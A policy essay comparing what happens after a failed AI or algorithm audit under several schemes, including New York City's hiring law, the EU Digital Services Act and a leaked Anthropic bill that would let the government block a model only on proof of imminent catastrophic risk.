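Lawmakers have been much readier to require audits than to require a passing result. Another proposal that separated the two was a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

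| Scheme | What follows a bad result | Can the government stop the product? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | The employer publishes the figures | Not under this law |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform must answer within a month, and the Commission may investigate and fine it | Only temporarily, through a court, in extreme cases |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Untested, as no audit has taken place | Untested |
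| White House accord | The auditor reports to a board committee | Not under the accord |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | The government could go to court | Only by showing an imminent catastrophic risk |

Publication is the weakest of these consequences when the people at risk can't choose the product, as with hiring software. It may affect a frontier developer more, because its customers include banks and governments that read such reports. The accord includes no promise to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the board.

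A fine works better if it exceeds what the company gains by not fixing the problem. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $6 billion, which any board would take seriously. New York's daily fines would be a minor expense for a large employer even if the city collected them regularly.

The power to block a model matters most for irreversible harms, and the wording of Anthropic's bill would have the most effect there. If an auditor reported that a new model could break into three of ten practice networks and that its safeguards failed against a patient attacker, the findings would be alarming, but a judge might well decide that they did not prove a catastrophe was imminent. By the time the government had such proof, criminals might already be using the model. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

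The case for a high standard of proof is that blocking a release can cost a company billions of dollars, and an official might do it on thin evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic had some experience of this, since export controls had taken two of its models off the market in June. A court hearing would force the government to explain itself. Congress could keep the hearing but lower the standard, for instance by letting a judge delay a release for 30 days if an independent audit had found a serious, specific danger. The government would have to find better evidence in that time or let the model go on sale.

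When Anthropic responded to the criticism, it did not publicly defend either side of that question. It said another part of the bill, which would have overridden some state laws, was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. The final wording could decide whether the Illinois audits take place.
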